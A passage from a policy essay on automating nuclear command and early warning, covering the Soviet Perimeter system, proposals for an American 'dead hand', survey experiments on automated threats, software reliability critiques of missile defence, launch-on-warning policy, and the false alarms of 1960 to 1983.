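For interceptors, the harm from a false alarm, *F*, is small over the defender's own territory but much larger over a rival's. If *F* were as large as the harm from missing a real attack, the defence should fire only when the chance of an attack was above 50 per cent. A crisis strengthens the case for automation by raising that chance, but weakens it by making a rival more likely to mistake a stray interceptor for an attack. Advance notice of launches would help, and a programmer could set the system to ignore any announced rocket, but an attacker could then announce one too.

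### Perimeter and the people in it

The Soviet Union came closest to automatic retaliation with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, the system monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

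Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes disagreement about how Perimeter functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, he writes, it would alert the General Staff and wait for a reply. If none came, it would give launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order.

In both accounts, people remained part of the launch process. Somebody had to activate Perimeter, the leadership could stop it by answering, and the authority to launch finally passed to an officer. The value of that officer's judgement is uncertain, because he would have been cut off from the leadership and known little beyond what the sensors reported, and he might have assumed that everyone he could have asked was dead. But he could have refused to launch, which a fully automatic system cannot do.

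Perimeter also depended on detecting nuclear explosions, so the false satellite warning that Petrov rejected in 1983 could not have triggered it alone. The system may even have made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it to ensure retaliation if they were killed had less reason to fire on a doubtful warning.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther, whose guide to deterrence Prager and Kaptanoglu criticised, had proposed an American equivalent with Curtis McGiffin three years earlier. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argued that Russian and Chinese modernisation was rapidly reducing the time American leaders would have to detect an attack and respond. By the time the pair published *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* in War on the Rocks five years later, China's arsenal was growing quickly and Russia had made nuclear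 threats over Ukraine. They wrote that "we do not know" whether the president could still make a timely and accurate decision to retaliate.

That worry is fair, because a missile from a nearby submarine would leave little time to respond. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summed up Lowther and McGiffin's remedy as giving AI control over the launch button. They later described it as an AI-enabled command system that would partly address the problem, which could mean something much milder.

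The benefits and risks of automatic retaliation depend on what triggers it. A system that waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, could retaliate after the president had been killed, but it could not save the silo missiles, which the attack would already have hit. A system that acted on warning could launch those missiles before they were hit, but a false alarm could start a war before anyone had time to object. The argument that leaders have too little time to decide supports a trigger on warning, which is by far the more dangerous kind, while a trigger on explosions is enough to address the fear of decapitation.

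Giving other people authority to launch is an older remedy, even for decapitation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated it for various circumstances. A rogue officer might launch without good reason, but an officer can also notice that a report makes no sense, and American submarines could still carry out a late order.

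The proposal won little support. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Schwartz and Horowitz find that very few scholars want to automate nuclear use. They list the usual fears about failure, hacking and excessive trust in the machine, and add two civilian examples. Automated flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs helped to wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars in minutes, though these losses, unlike the destruction of a city, were recovered.

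Mineiro wants AI in almost all of NC3, but she too makes an exception for automated release of nuclear weapons "with humans not on the loop", according to the transcript of her debate with Scharre, CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*. Taken literally, her wording would still allow an automated launch that a person only supervised, though she may not have meant that.

### Why a threat might work better without a person

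A different argument for automatic retaliation relies on the machine's inability to reconsider. A country might threaten to use nuclear weapons unless its opponent backs down, even though the opponent could destroy it in return. Carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so the opponent may not believe it. A machine that will launch whatever the consequences makes the threat more credible.

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of this logic. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver can still swerve. Schelling also imagined two climbers tied together. A threat to jump is hard to believe, but a climber who moves closer to the edge makes a fatal slip more likely for both, and the other may give in to end the danger.

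The opponent's choice can be written down. Let *q* be the chance of a nuclear strike if it defies the threat, *a* the chance of an accidental strike even if it complies, *L* its loss from a strike and *G* what it gains by defying. It does better to comply when

(*q* − *a*)*L* > *G*.

Automation raises *q*, which strengthens the threat. But an unreliable machine also raises *a*, and an opponent that expects a strike whatever it does has no reason to comply.

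The opponent must also know about the machine and believe in it. The Soviet Union never announced Perimeter, which fits a system built to ensure retaliation rather than to frighten anyone. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) admit in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state could hardly prove its response was automatic, because showing the source code might reveal weaknesses. States would therefore be tempted to bluff. Leaders also dislike giving up control, so an opponent has some reason to doubt that they have done so.

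### Testing automated threats on voters and MPs

No state is known to have used an automated nuclear threat to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested such a threat in surveys, reporting the results in a 2025 preprint and a January 2026 journal article. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030, and that Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin kept the decision to launch, while in the other AI would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

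| Participants | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked | Willingness to back down |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the UK public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the UK public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| 117 UK MPs, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points higher with automation |

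In the first survey, 20 per cent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the ordinary one. The automated threat in that survey stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement from the later surveys because a real system might have an override. Each member of the public read one version of the threat, but each MP read both, in random order, because there were so few MPs.

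The MPs' answers are the most relevant and the hardest to explain. They became less willing to defy Russia, though they did not think a nuclear strike any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, or that they expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the nine-point shift amounts to only about ten of the 117 MPs, and people who see two versions side by side may feel they ought to answer them differently.

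In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of a mistaken Russian strike, even if NATO kept out, by over 13 points, about as much as it raised the perceived chance of a deliberate one. In the formula, *q* and *a* rose together, so the reason to comply hardly changed, yet people were more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of an accident may itself push people to give in. That makes sense if backing down would lead Russia to switch the machine off, but respondents were not told that it would.

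An automated nuclear threat from Russia provoked less of a backlash than the researchers expected. It did not significantly increase the public's sense of threat or its support for military spending compared with an ordinary nuclear threat. According to the preprint, it did increase both compared with a vague threat that did not mention nuclear weapons.

The surveys are modest evidence that automation could help a state bully others. They are much weaker evidence about Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, which was meant to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. Retaliation for such an attack is already fairly believable, so automating it could add less credibility. Participants were also told as a fact that the system was on, while a real government would have to guess whether it was.

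### Who would be tempted

Horowitz expects a state's interest in dangerous automation to depend on how much it trusts its second-strike capability. A state that fears losing its leaders and missiles in a first strike may accept the risk of a machine launching by mistake, while one that is sure it could retaliate after an attack has little to gain from such a machine. This would explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI at the core of nuclear command. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted.

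Horowitz presents this as a prediction, since there is hardly any evidence yet on how states will use AI in nuclear systems. Perimeter fits the prediction, because the Soviet Union feared decapitation. Russia fits it less well. It has a large arsenal but has still shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo, an interest he attributes to its conventional weakness. He also thinks that autocrats who distrust their soldiers might prefer machines that cannot disobey. AI Frontiers expected such leaders to be especially unwilling to share the authority to launch, but an autocrat might not think he is sharing it with a machine that follows his instructions.

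AI could also weaken the confidence this argument depends on. If drones and algorithms could track mobile missile launchers and submarines, the states that rely on those weapons might fear losing them in a first strike. Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon, because launchers would move while the attacker's weapons were on their way, and tracking submarines would require communication underwater, which is difficult.

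Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that nuclear states should strengthen their second-strike forces, which would give them less reason to automate and make them harder to coerce. They also want a treaty against automatic launch, though they accept that checking compliance might be impossible. Horowitz adds that the states least sure of their forces would be the least willing to sign.

Missile defence complicates the remedy, because one country's shield can weaken another's confidence that it could retaliate. Trump's executive order, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, promises to guarantee America's "secure second-strike capability", but a rival that expected Golden Dome to stop its few surviving missiles would become less sure of its own. Russia, with about 330 ICBMs and 192 submarine-launched missiles, has little to fear from the stage planned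 for 2028. North Korea has more reason to worry, because US intelligence expects it to have only fifty ICBMs by 2035. The first stage of Golden Dome is aimed at countries like North Korea, and by Horowitz's reasoning it could give them a stronger motive to automate retaliation.

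## The case for not depending on judgement within minutes

An officer, a program or an automatic launch system would have only minutes to assess an attack, and none has been tested in a real one. Some critics conclude that none of them can be trusted to do this, and that governments should arrange their forces so that they don't depend on such quick judgements. Carter (1985), a physicist who later became US defence secretary, wrote in Scientific American of the "unsettling" possibility that even the best equipment and training would leave some uncertainty about nuclear war, because it has no precedent. A more detailed argument for this general worry emerged the same year, in a dispute over missile defence software.

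### Parnas's objections

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to look for a way, and appointed a panel to advise on its computing. Parnas, a member of the panel, resigned in June 1985 and gave his reasons in eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He thought that nobody could ever trust the software SDI needed, and wrote that he had no political objection to the project. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years.

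Part of Parnas's argument is about software in general. A bridge under slightly more weight bends slightly more, so engineers can test a few loads and infer the rest. A program can work for one input and fail badly for a nearly identical one, and it has too many possible states to test them all. Just 300 yes-or-no values allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Programmers therefore work by trial and error, releasing a program once new errors turn up slowly enough and repairing it as users find more. Parnas argued that they could not work this way on missile defence.

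Programmers would have to guess what the enemy would do. Software that aims interceptors contains assumptions about how warheads and decoys move and how they look to a sensor. An enemy could make some of these assumptions wrong on the day of battle, and a small error in the program could then be fatal.

The enemy could also attack the sensors, the computers and the links between them. Parnas had seen engineers build systems that keep working when a part breaks, but only where past failures showed what to expect, parts broke rarely and independently, the system had spare capacity, and a late answer did no lasting harm. A missile defence under attack would meet none of these conditions.

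Nobody could test the software realistically, because that would require a nuclear attack. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software requires ground tests, then flights that closely imitate battle, and faults still appear in combat. Programmers can fix these during an ordinary war. Helicopters flew programmers to Navy ships, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls. A nuclear missile war would be over before anyone found the fault.

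The program would also have to meet strict deadlines without its designers knowing how many targets it would face, and it would be much larger than any that programmers had attempted. Even if the system worked, nobody would have good reason to rely on it. Parnas wrote, "We will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded."

A mathematical proof that the program is correct might make up for the lack of tests. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a note written that July, objected that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. Parnas had seen proofs only for programs well under 500 lines. In 2009 an Australian team verified the core of an operating system, which was almost 9,000 lines long. But a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, and nobody knew what to specify for a nuclear missile war.

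### A looser design

The rest of the panel thought the software was feasible. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) criticised the contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software as an accessory that would account for less than 5 per cent of the cost. Their designs relied on close coordination of the whole defence. The group preferred small clusters of satellites that could act on their own data, under a central command. Two satellites might then waste shots by firing at the same missile, but the group found that tight coordination improved performance by only about 20 per cent.

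A looser design would let engineers test small parts and infer how the whole would perform. The Eastport Study Group pointed out that planners already do this with offensive missiles. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, they expect about 80 per cent of such missiles to hit in a war, because one missile's failure doesn't usually cause another's. Engineers could also feed simulated attacks into satellites already in orbit.

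This inference depends on the weapons failing independently. With 100 independent weapons that each have an 80 per cent chance of hitting, a defender can expect about 80 hits and will rarely get fewer than 70. But suppose a mass attack also has a one in ten chance of triggering the same fault in every weapon, so that none of them hits. Tests of single weapons would not reveal that risk.

A system can fail even when every part works as designed. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced a normal burst of sensor noise as they unfolded, the software registered this as touchdown and shut off the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. In 2005 the Missile Defense Agency used a method based on Leveson's work to look for ways that American defences might launch an interceptor by mistake. In one published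 example, disguised as a fictional system, a computer sends a command to enable a launch, receives data identifying the target as friendly, and sends a second command to cancel the first. The two commands travel on different channels, so the cancellation can arrive first.

Separate tests of the computer and the launcher would probably miss this fault. Golden Dome's first stage, which will mostly connect existing systems, could have many such faults. But the analysts found this one on paper rather than in a war, which supports the Eastport group's belief that good design can remove some faults in advance.

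The two sides also judged the software by different standards. Parnas took Reagan's goal literally. The Eastport group did not expect early deployments to be nearly perfect, and wanted mainly to make Soviet planners doubt that an attack would succeed, which an imperfect defence can do. But the group admitted that there could never be a full-scale test "short of a war", so Parnas was right about any defence that a country's survival would depend on.

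### Software that learns

The AI that Parnas called dangerous in 1985 used rules of thumb taken from human experts. He asked whether any human could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, since without an expert there would be no rules to copy. Machine learning doesn't need such an expert because it learns from examples. It also seems to solve the problem of the missing specification, since nobody has to write down everything the program should recognise. But engineers still choose the examples, and an enemy can build a decoy that resembles none of them. Engineers can retrain a program between attacks in a long conventional war, but not during a nuclear attack that lasts half an hour.

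The Eastport reply is weakened more, because if every satellite runs a copy of the same trained program, a decoy that fools one will fool them all, however loosely the satellites work together. Testing one satellite would then be little help in predicting how many would fail at once. Training the programs separately would make their failures only partly independent.

Leveson argued in 2019 that AI should be kept out of NC3 altogether, because nobody can give adequate assurance that it will work. AI has since become far more capable, but that doesn't prove it is reliable, which was her objection. A complete ban still seems too strict, since it would also exclude low-risk uses such as looking for broken sensors.

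### From defence to warning

Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, applied similar reasoning to early warning. Daily use exposes routine faults in warning systems, but nobody can test the systems with both countries on high alert without creating a dangerous crisis.

He considered specification the hardest problem, because designers have to foresee everything that might happen. In 1960 an American warning radar mistook the rising moon for a massive attack because nobody had thought to account for it. A proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the error.

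Borning did not believe that the American false alerts of 1979 and 1980 had come close to starting a war. People had time under the procedures to notice that the computers were wrong, and they did. He was more worried about a crisis, in which officers would be less ready to blame a computer and one country's alert could trigger the other's. He also expected the growing volume of sensor data to leave people less and less time to check the computers' analysis of it.

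The same lack of time is bidt's objection to AI in early warning, a convincing one for a crew with three minutes. The crew could read the program's reasons, but to check its conclusion properly they would need to look at evidence it didn't use. Feeding political intelligence into the program wouldn't solve the problem, because that information is usually uncertain too.

### Whether a good organisation is enough

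Airlines and power companies also run complicated systems that they cannot test in every condition, and they usually do so safely. Sociologists disagree about how far good organisation can explain this. Normal accident theory, which Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

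According to high-reliability theory, well-run organisations can largely prevent such accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists practices recommended by the theory, including constant training, learning from near misses, and using simulation and imagination to identify new ways that things could fail.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the history of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's. In *Limits of safety* he argues that backup safety devices often create hidden faults that disable several devices at once, that tight coupling makes one failure quickly cause others, and that people's narrow interests keep organisations from learning from accidents.

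Backups can introduce faults of their own, as they did on the first American space shuttle. According to Borning, it had four main computers running the same software, so that the others could carry on if one broke. A repair to that software left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would be out of step when switched on. This happened and delayed the launch. A single computer could not have had this fault, because it would have had no others to keep in step with. In June 1980, tight coupling allowed one faulty chip to lead about 100 bomber crews to start their engines.

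Sagan also discovered previously unknown near-accidents. These don't settle the dispute, because an optimist can credit the safety system for preventing each accident, while a pessimist can credit luck. Normal accident theory is also hard to refute, since it doesn't predict when an accident will happen.

High-reliability theory is hard to apply to nuclear warning for a different reason. The crew of an aircraft carrier, a common example in the theory, lands planes every day and sees each mistake immediately. A warning crew gets such feedback on false alarms but never on a real attack. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) similarly argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the theory's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Good practices can make false alarms rarer, but nobody can show that the alarms become rare enough.

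### Removing the deadline

The most direct remedy is to give up launch on warning. If a country retaliates only after nuclear explosions, a false alarm becomes clear within about half an hour, when nothing lands. The crew and the president can both be wrong about the warning without starting a war. Borning describes a stricter proposal by Blair, "no immediate second use", under which a country would wait 24 hours after an attack before retaliating. Blair later called for the United States to scrap its silo missiles as well, since they create the pressure to launch quickly.

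This remedy works only for retaliation, because a government must decide whether to intercept a warhead before it explodes. For missile defence, a government can at most plan as if its interceptors might not work.

Lowering alert levels would physically delay a launch, so that waiting would not depend on a promise. Technicians could, for example, store warheads away from their missiles, so that a launch would take hours or days. A president could then not launch within minutes because of a false alarm, even if everyone on the conference call expected a launch. The danger is that in a crisis, both countries might race to put the warheads back. Each would see the other doing so, and whichever finished first would have a brief advantage.

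Shared warning data could prevent some false alarms from becoming serious. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would exchange data on missile launches, but it never opened. Officers at such a centre could quickly identify a research rocket or a launch by a third country. The centre would be less useful if one government suspected the other of attacking, because an attacker would also deny launching anything. A continuous feed of raw sensor data would be harder to fake than a message.

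Fail-safe reviews, a more modest measure, are regular, independent examinations of how nuclear systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for reviews that take account of AI. It warns that AI may undo three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. Parnas and Borning would say that the last was already false for missile defence and for warning in a crisis. Independent reviewers could still find faults that an organisation had reasons to overlook, which was one of Sagan's concerns, but their reviews wouldn't give the president any more time.

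### Present policies

The United States says it does not rely on launch on warning. In 1981 Reagan signed a directive telling the armed forces not to depend on irrevocably launching missiles in response to a report of attack, and a White House official repeated the point in 1997. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said that the country could launch under attack but did not have to do so in order to retaliate.

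Practice has been different. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, as saying that the policy assumed the country could absorb the first wave of an attack, but that "at the operational level it was never accepted". President Obama told the Pentagon to reduce its reliance on launch on warning, yet in 2018 Blair reported that exercises still put pressure on the president to decide quickly. Another declaration would probably change little unless the exercises and the forces changed too.

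Russia openly keeps the option of launching on warning of an attack. Its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use on reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to attack Russia or its allies. It also covers a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. The doctrine doesn't require a launch in either case.

China is also moving toward launch on warning, according to the Pentagon's 2024 and 2025 reports, though most of its forces had not adopted it by 2023. Chinese military writers have suggested that launch on warning is compatible with the country's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but this is true only if the warning is correct. Analysts attribute the shift partly to American missile defences and precise conventional weapons, which could leave China with too few missiles to retaliate.

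### What waiting could cost

Supporters of launch on warning fear that a country that promised to wait would invite an attack on its silos. The United States could lose as many as 400 missiles before it fired any of them. Borning quotes General Ellis of Strategic Air Command, who wanted to keep the option because an enemy "cannot be certain it will not be used". An attacker who might hit only empty silos has less reason to attack.

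This benefit has to be weighed against the risk of a mistake. Let *a* be the yearly chance of a deliberate attack if the country gives up launch on warning, *b* the chance if it keeps it, and *m* the yearly chance of a mistaken launch. If the two wars would be equally bad, keeping the option makes the country safer only when

*a* − *b* > *m*.

Since *b* cannot be less than zero, the benefit cannot be greater than *a*. If surviving submarines already keep the risk of attack down to 1 in 10,000 a year, launch on warning helps only if the yearly chance of a mistaken launch is lower than that, and nobody has good enough evidence to show that it is.

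The case for waiting depends heavily on the submarines. Blair writes that two are normally ready to fire in the Pacific, with about 200 warheads between them, and that the submarine force can wait months for orders. A country that expected even one submarine to survive would have little reason to attack the silos. If an enemy had a 50 per cent chance of finding each of four submarines, and those chances were independent, it would find all four only 1 time in 16. But a new detection method that worked against one would probably work against the others. Horowitz doubts that such a method will come soon, but a government that gave up launch on warning would want to keep checking for one.

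The physicist Richard Garwin proposed that, if submarines became vulnerable, the United States should be ready to launch about 50 unarmed missiles on warning and arm them in flight only on a further command. Borning objected that the plan relied on infrared satellites alone, giving up the rule of dual phenomenology. He added that the Soviet Union would see 50 missiles coming and couldn't know they were unarmed. He also objected more broadly to keeping launch on warning for crises only, because a country would switch on a system it didn't fully trust just when it most needed to be careful.

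Russia and China would find it harder to wait, because Russia has more of its missiles on land and China has fewer weapons that it can count on to survive an attack. The United States could still give up launch on warning unilaterally. That would make its own false alarms much less dangerous, but would not do the same for Russia's.

Submarines also need someone to give them an order, so a president who feared a decapitation attack would still have a reason to hurry. Blair therefore wants the Pentagon to prioritise protecting command and communications over new missiles, and to be able to move the president and possible successors quickly to command posts that would survive.

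## What the false alarms since 1960 show

Since at least 1960, warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening, but none of these reports has led to a nuclear launch. Five cases show how people came to doubt the machines. In a sixth, in Hawaii, a person raised the false alarm. The evidence is uneven. Declassified memos and official investigations cover the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 almost minute by minute, while the account of the most famous case, the Soviet alarm of 1983, rests largely on one officer's memories.

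### Thousands of alarms, four of them serious

After two false alarms in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they counted the conferences that American command posts held from January 1979 to June 1980. There were 3,703 routine missile display conferences and 147 about possible threats to North America, or about seven conferences a day in total. (Barrett and colleagues' figures of 43 to 255 a year seem to cover only the possible threats.) Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference with the president.

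Two of the four serious alarms began at the sensors. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. According to the memo Odom wrote that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a West Coast radar had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". On 5 October, he reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (Odom, 1979) that the cause was still undetermined and that a falling Soviet space object now seemed less likely. A year later, Hart and Goldwater nevertheless gave a falling rocket body as the cause, without mentioning any doubt.

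The alarm of March 1980 came from real Soviet missiles, launched from near the Kuril Islands for training. One of them seemed as if it might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers ended the threat assessment conference after five minutes, once they had worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, as Odom recorded in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

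NORAD's own computers caused the other two serious alarms. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had kept no records of such errors before June 1980, though its spokesmen guessed that two or three happened each year. Four are now known from those eighteen months. Two of them reached a threat assessment conference, as did two of the thousands of alarms that began at the sensors. Computer errors were rare but could be much more alarming, because a sensor error usually produces a report of one strange object, while a computer fault can produce a false report of an attack by hundreds of missiles.

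### The moon over Greenland, 1960

In October 1960 a new warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a missile attack. Its pulses had bounced off the rising moon. The echoes took about two and a half seconds to return, far longer than a missile's would, so the computer apparently matched them to later pulses and placed the objects much nearer than the moon.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), people quickly understood that the report was false. It is uncertain how many minutes that took and how far the alert went. In popular accounts, a senior NORAD officer asked where Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was and learned that he was in New York. Khrushchev was in fact there for a United Nations meeting, which made a Soviet attack that day seem unlikely. But the Archive's account does not include the officer's question, so it is unclear how much political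 considerations contributed to ending the alarm.

### Test data at NORAD, 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, more than 200 of them from submarines, according to the National Security Archive. Engineers were testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated attack somehow got into the live display. The Archive calls the usual explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, which might have been a human error, a computer error or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but officials refused for lack of money. After the alarm, the government spent $16 million on a separate test centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report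 by the GAO, the audit office of Congress.

The best account of the alarm itself is Defence Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the alarm was false and began to alert others. But satellites and some radars also sent their data directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Officers there noticed within a minute that the sensors were working normally and showed no attack. Brown wrote that officers conclusively rejected the alarm in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

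Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Kimball (2019) wrote that American bomber and missile forces also "went on full alert", but Brown reported that nobody raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown had a reason to reassure Carter, but his top-secret report, written within two weeks of the alarm, is still better evidence than an article for its fortieth anniversary.

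The details of the 1979 false alarm weaken Lin's argument that an AI combining the sensor data would almost certainly have reported an attack. The false data entered at NORAD, not at the satellites and radars, so a program that received the sensors' data directly could have found the mismatch with NORAD's data at least as quickly as the officers did. Lin would be right about a program that received its data after the error had entered.

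Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, who advised the State Department on Soviet policy, took it more seriously and wrote that American "complacency" about such alarms disturbed him.

### A failed chip, 1980

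NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May 1980 a faulty chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. On 28 May a screen at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and one at the Pentagon's alternate command post in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began to look for the fault.

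At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC's officers phoned NORAD, where the staff had seen nothing. NORAD's screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see what NORAD was sending out. Within about two minutes of the first report, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. SAC's screen cleared, then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), which Brown sent to Carter four days after the alarm, gives this sequence.

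Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. RAND points out that dual phenomenology could not prevent the false display. Still, the lack of supporting sensor data helped officers reject it quickly.

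Even so, the alarm lasted 33 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer raised it to a threat assessment conference after everyone had stopped believing it. An airborne command post in the Pacific then took off under the conference's procedures, though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater explained the conference as a way of ending the incident and making sure everybody knew it was over. Podvig's reconstruction, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), calls that explanation "way too generous". Podvig finds no good reason why the officers, who were following checklists, did not end the alarm much sooner. None of the checklists had an option for an officer who did not trust the machine.

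The fault returned on 6 June, when NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce it. A program installed to catch the error failed to do so in time. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, and took 17 minutes to call off the alert, although NORAD had rejected the data almost at once. Podvig argues this shows that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything".

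SAC had some reason to react as it did. In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Brown explained to Carter that SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air, so it had to raise their readiness after any warning, however unlikely. Starting the engines carried little risk in itself, and bombers caught on the ground would be lost. It could be more dangerous if the other side noticed. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, a US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

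The chip may not explain all the false missile counts. Podvig points out that inserting 2s would not produce the 9,000 missiles of 28 May, or the six that the Pentagon's screen showed on 6 June. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

Brzezinski's story of a night-time warning call probably belongs to the alarm of 3 June 1980. He was woken and told that 2,200 missiles were coming, and was about to call the president when Odom rang back to say it was a mistake. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball dated it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits the June alarm, and so do the numbers, since 2,020 and 200 add up to 2,220, which is close to the figure in the story. However, the story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski, and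 the chronologies of the alarm do not mention it.

Official judgements of the danger differed. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to nuclear war. The GAO thought the recent alarms had "nearly caused an international crisis", and GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Hart and Goldwater seem right about a launch, because the alarm never led to a conference with the president, who alone could order one. The GAO had a fair point about the dangers short of a launch. Its report is less reliable on how far the second June alarm went. It lists a threat assessment conference on 6 June, but Brown's memo and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, both contradict this.

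### Petrov and the Oko satellites, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko early warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered a satellite's infrared sensor. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre south of Moscow, told his superiors within minutes that it was a false alarm. He could not rule out an attack on the grounds that relations were good. Chatham House, the British think tank, describes distrust between the two countries at the time as close to its highest ever, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

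He later gave several reasons for his decision. In the best-known account, he told the Washington Post in 1999 that he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, but he also described "a funny feeling in my gut". In 2013 he told the BBC that the alert had seemed suspiciously strong and clear, and that operators watching the satellite's images had seen no missile. He added that he had never been certain, and put the odds at fifty-fifty. In other interviews he stressed that the system was new and he did not fully trust it, or that the ground radars had found nothing.

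These reasons could all be true, but they range from an understanding of strategy to familiarity with a machine, and he gave them in interviews many years after the event. Podvig, who repeats the five-missile explanation, adds that the truth is "a bit more complicated".

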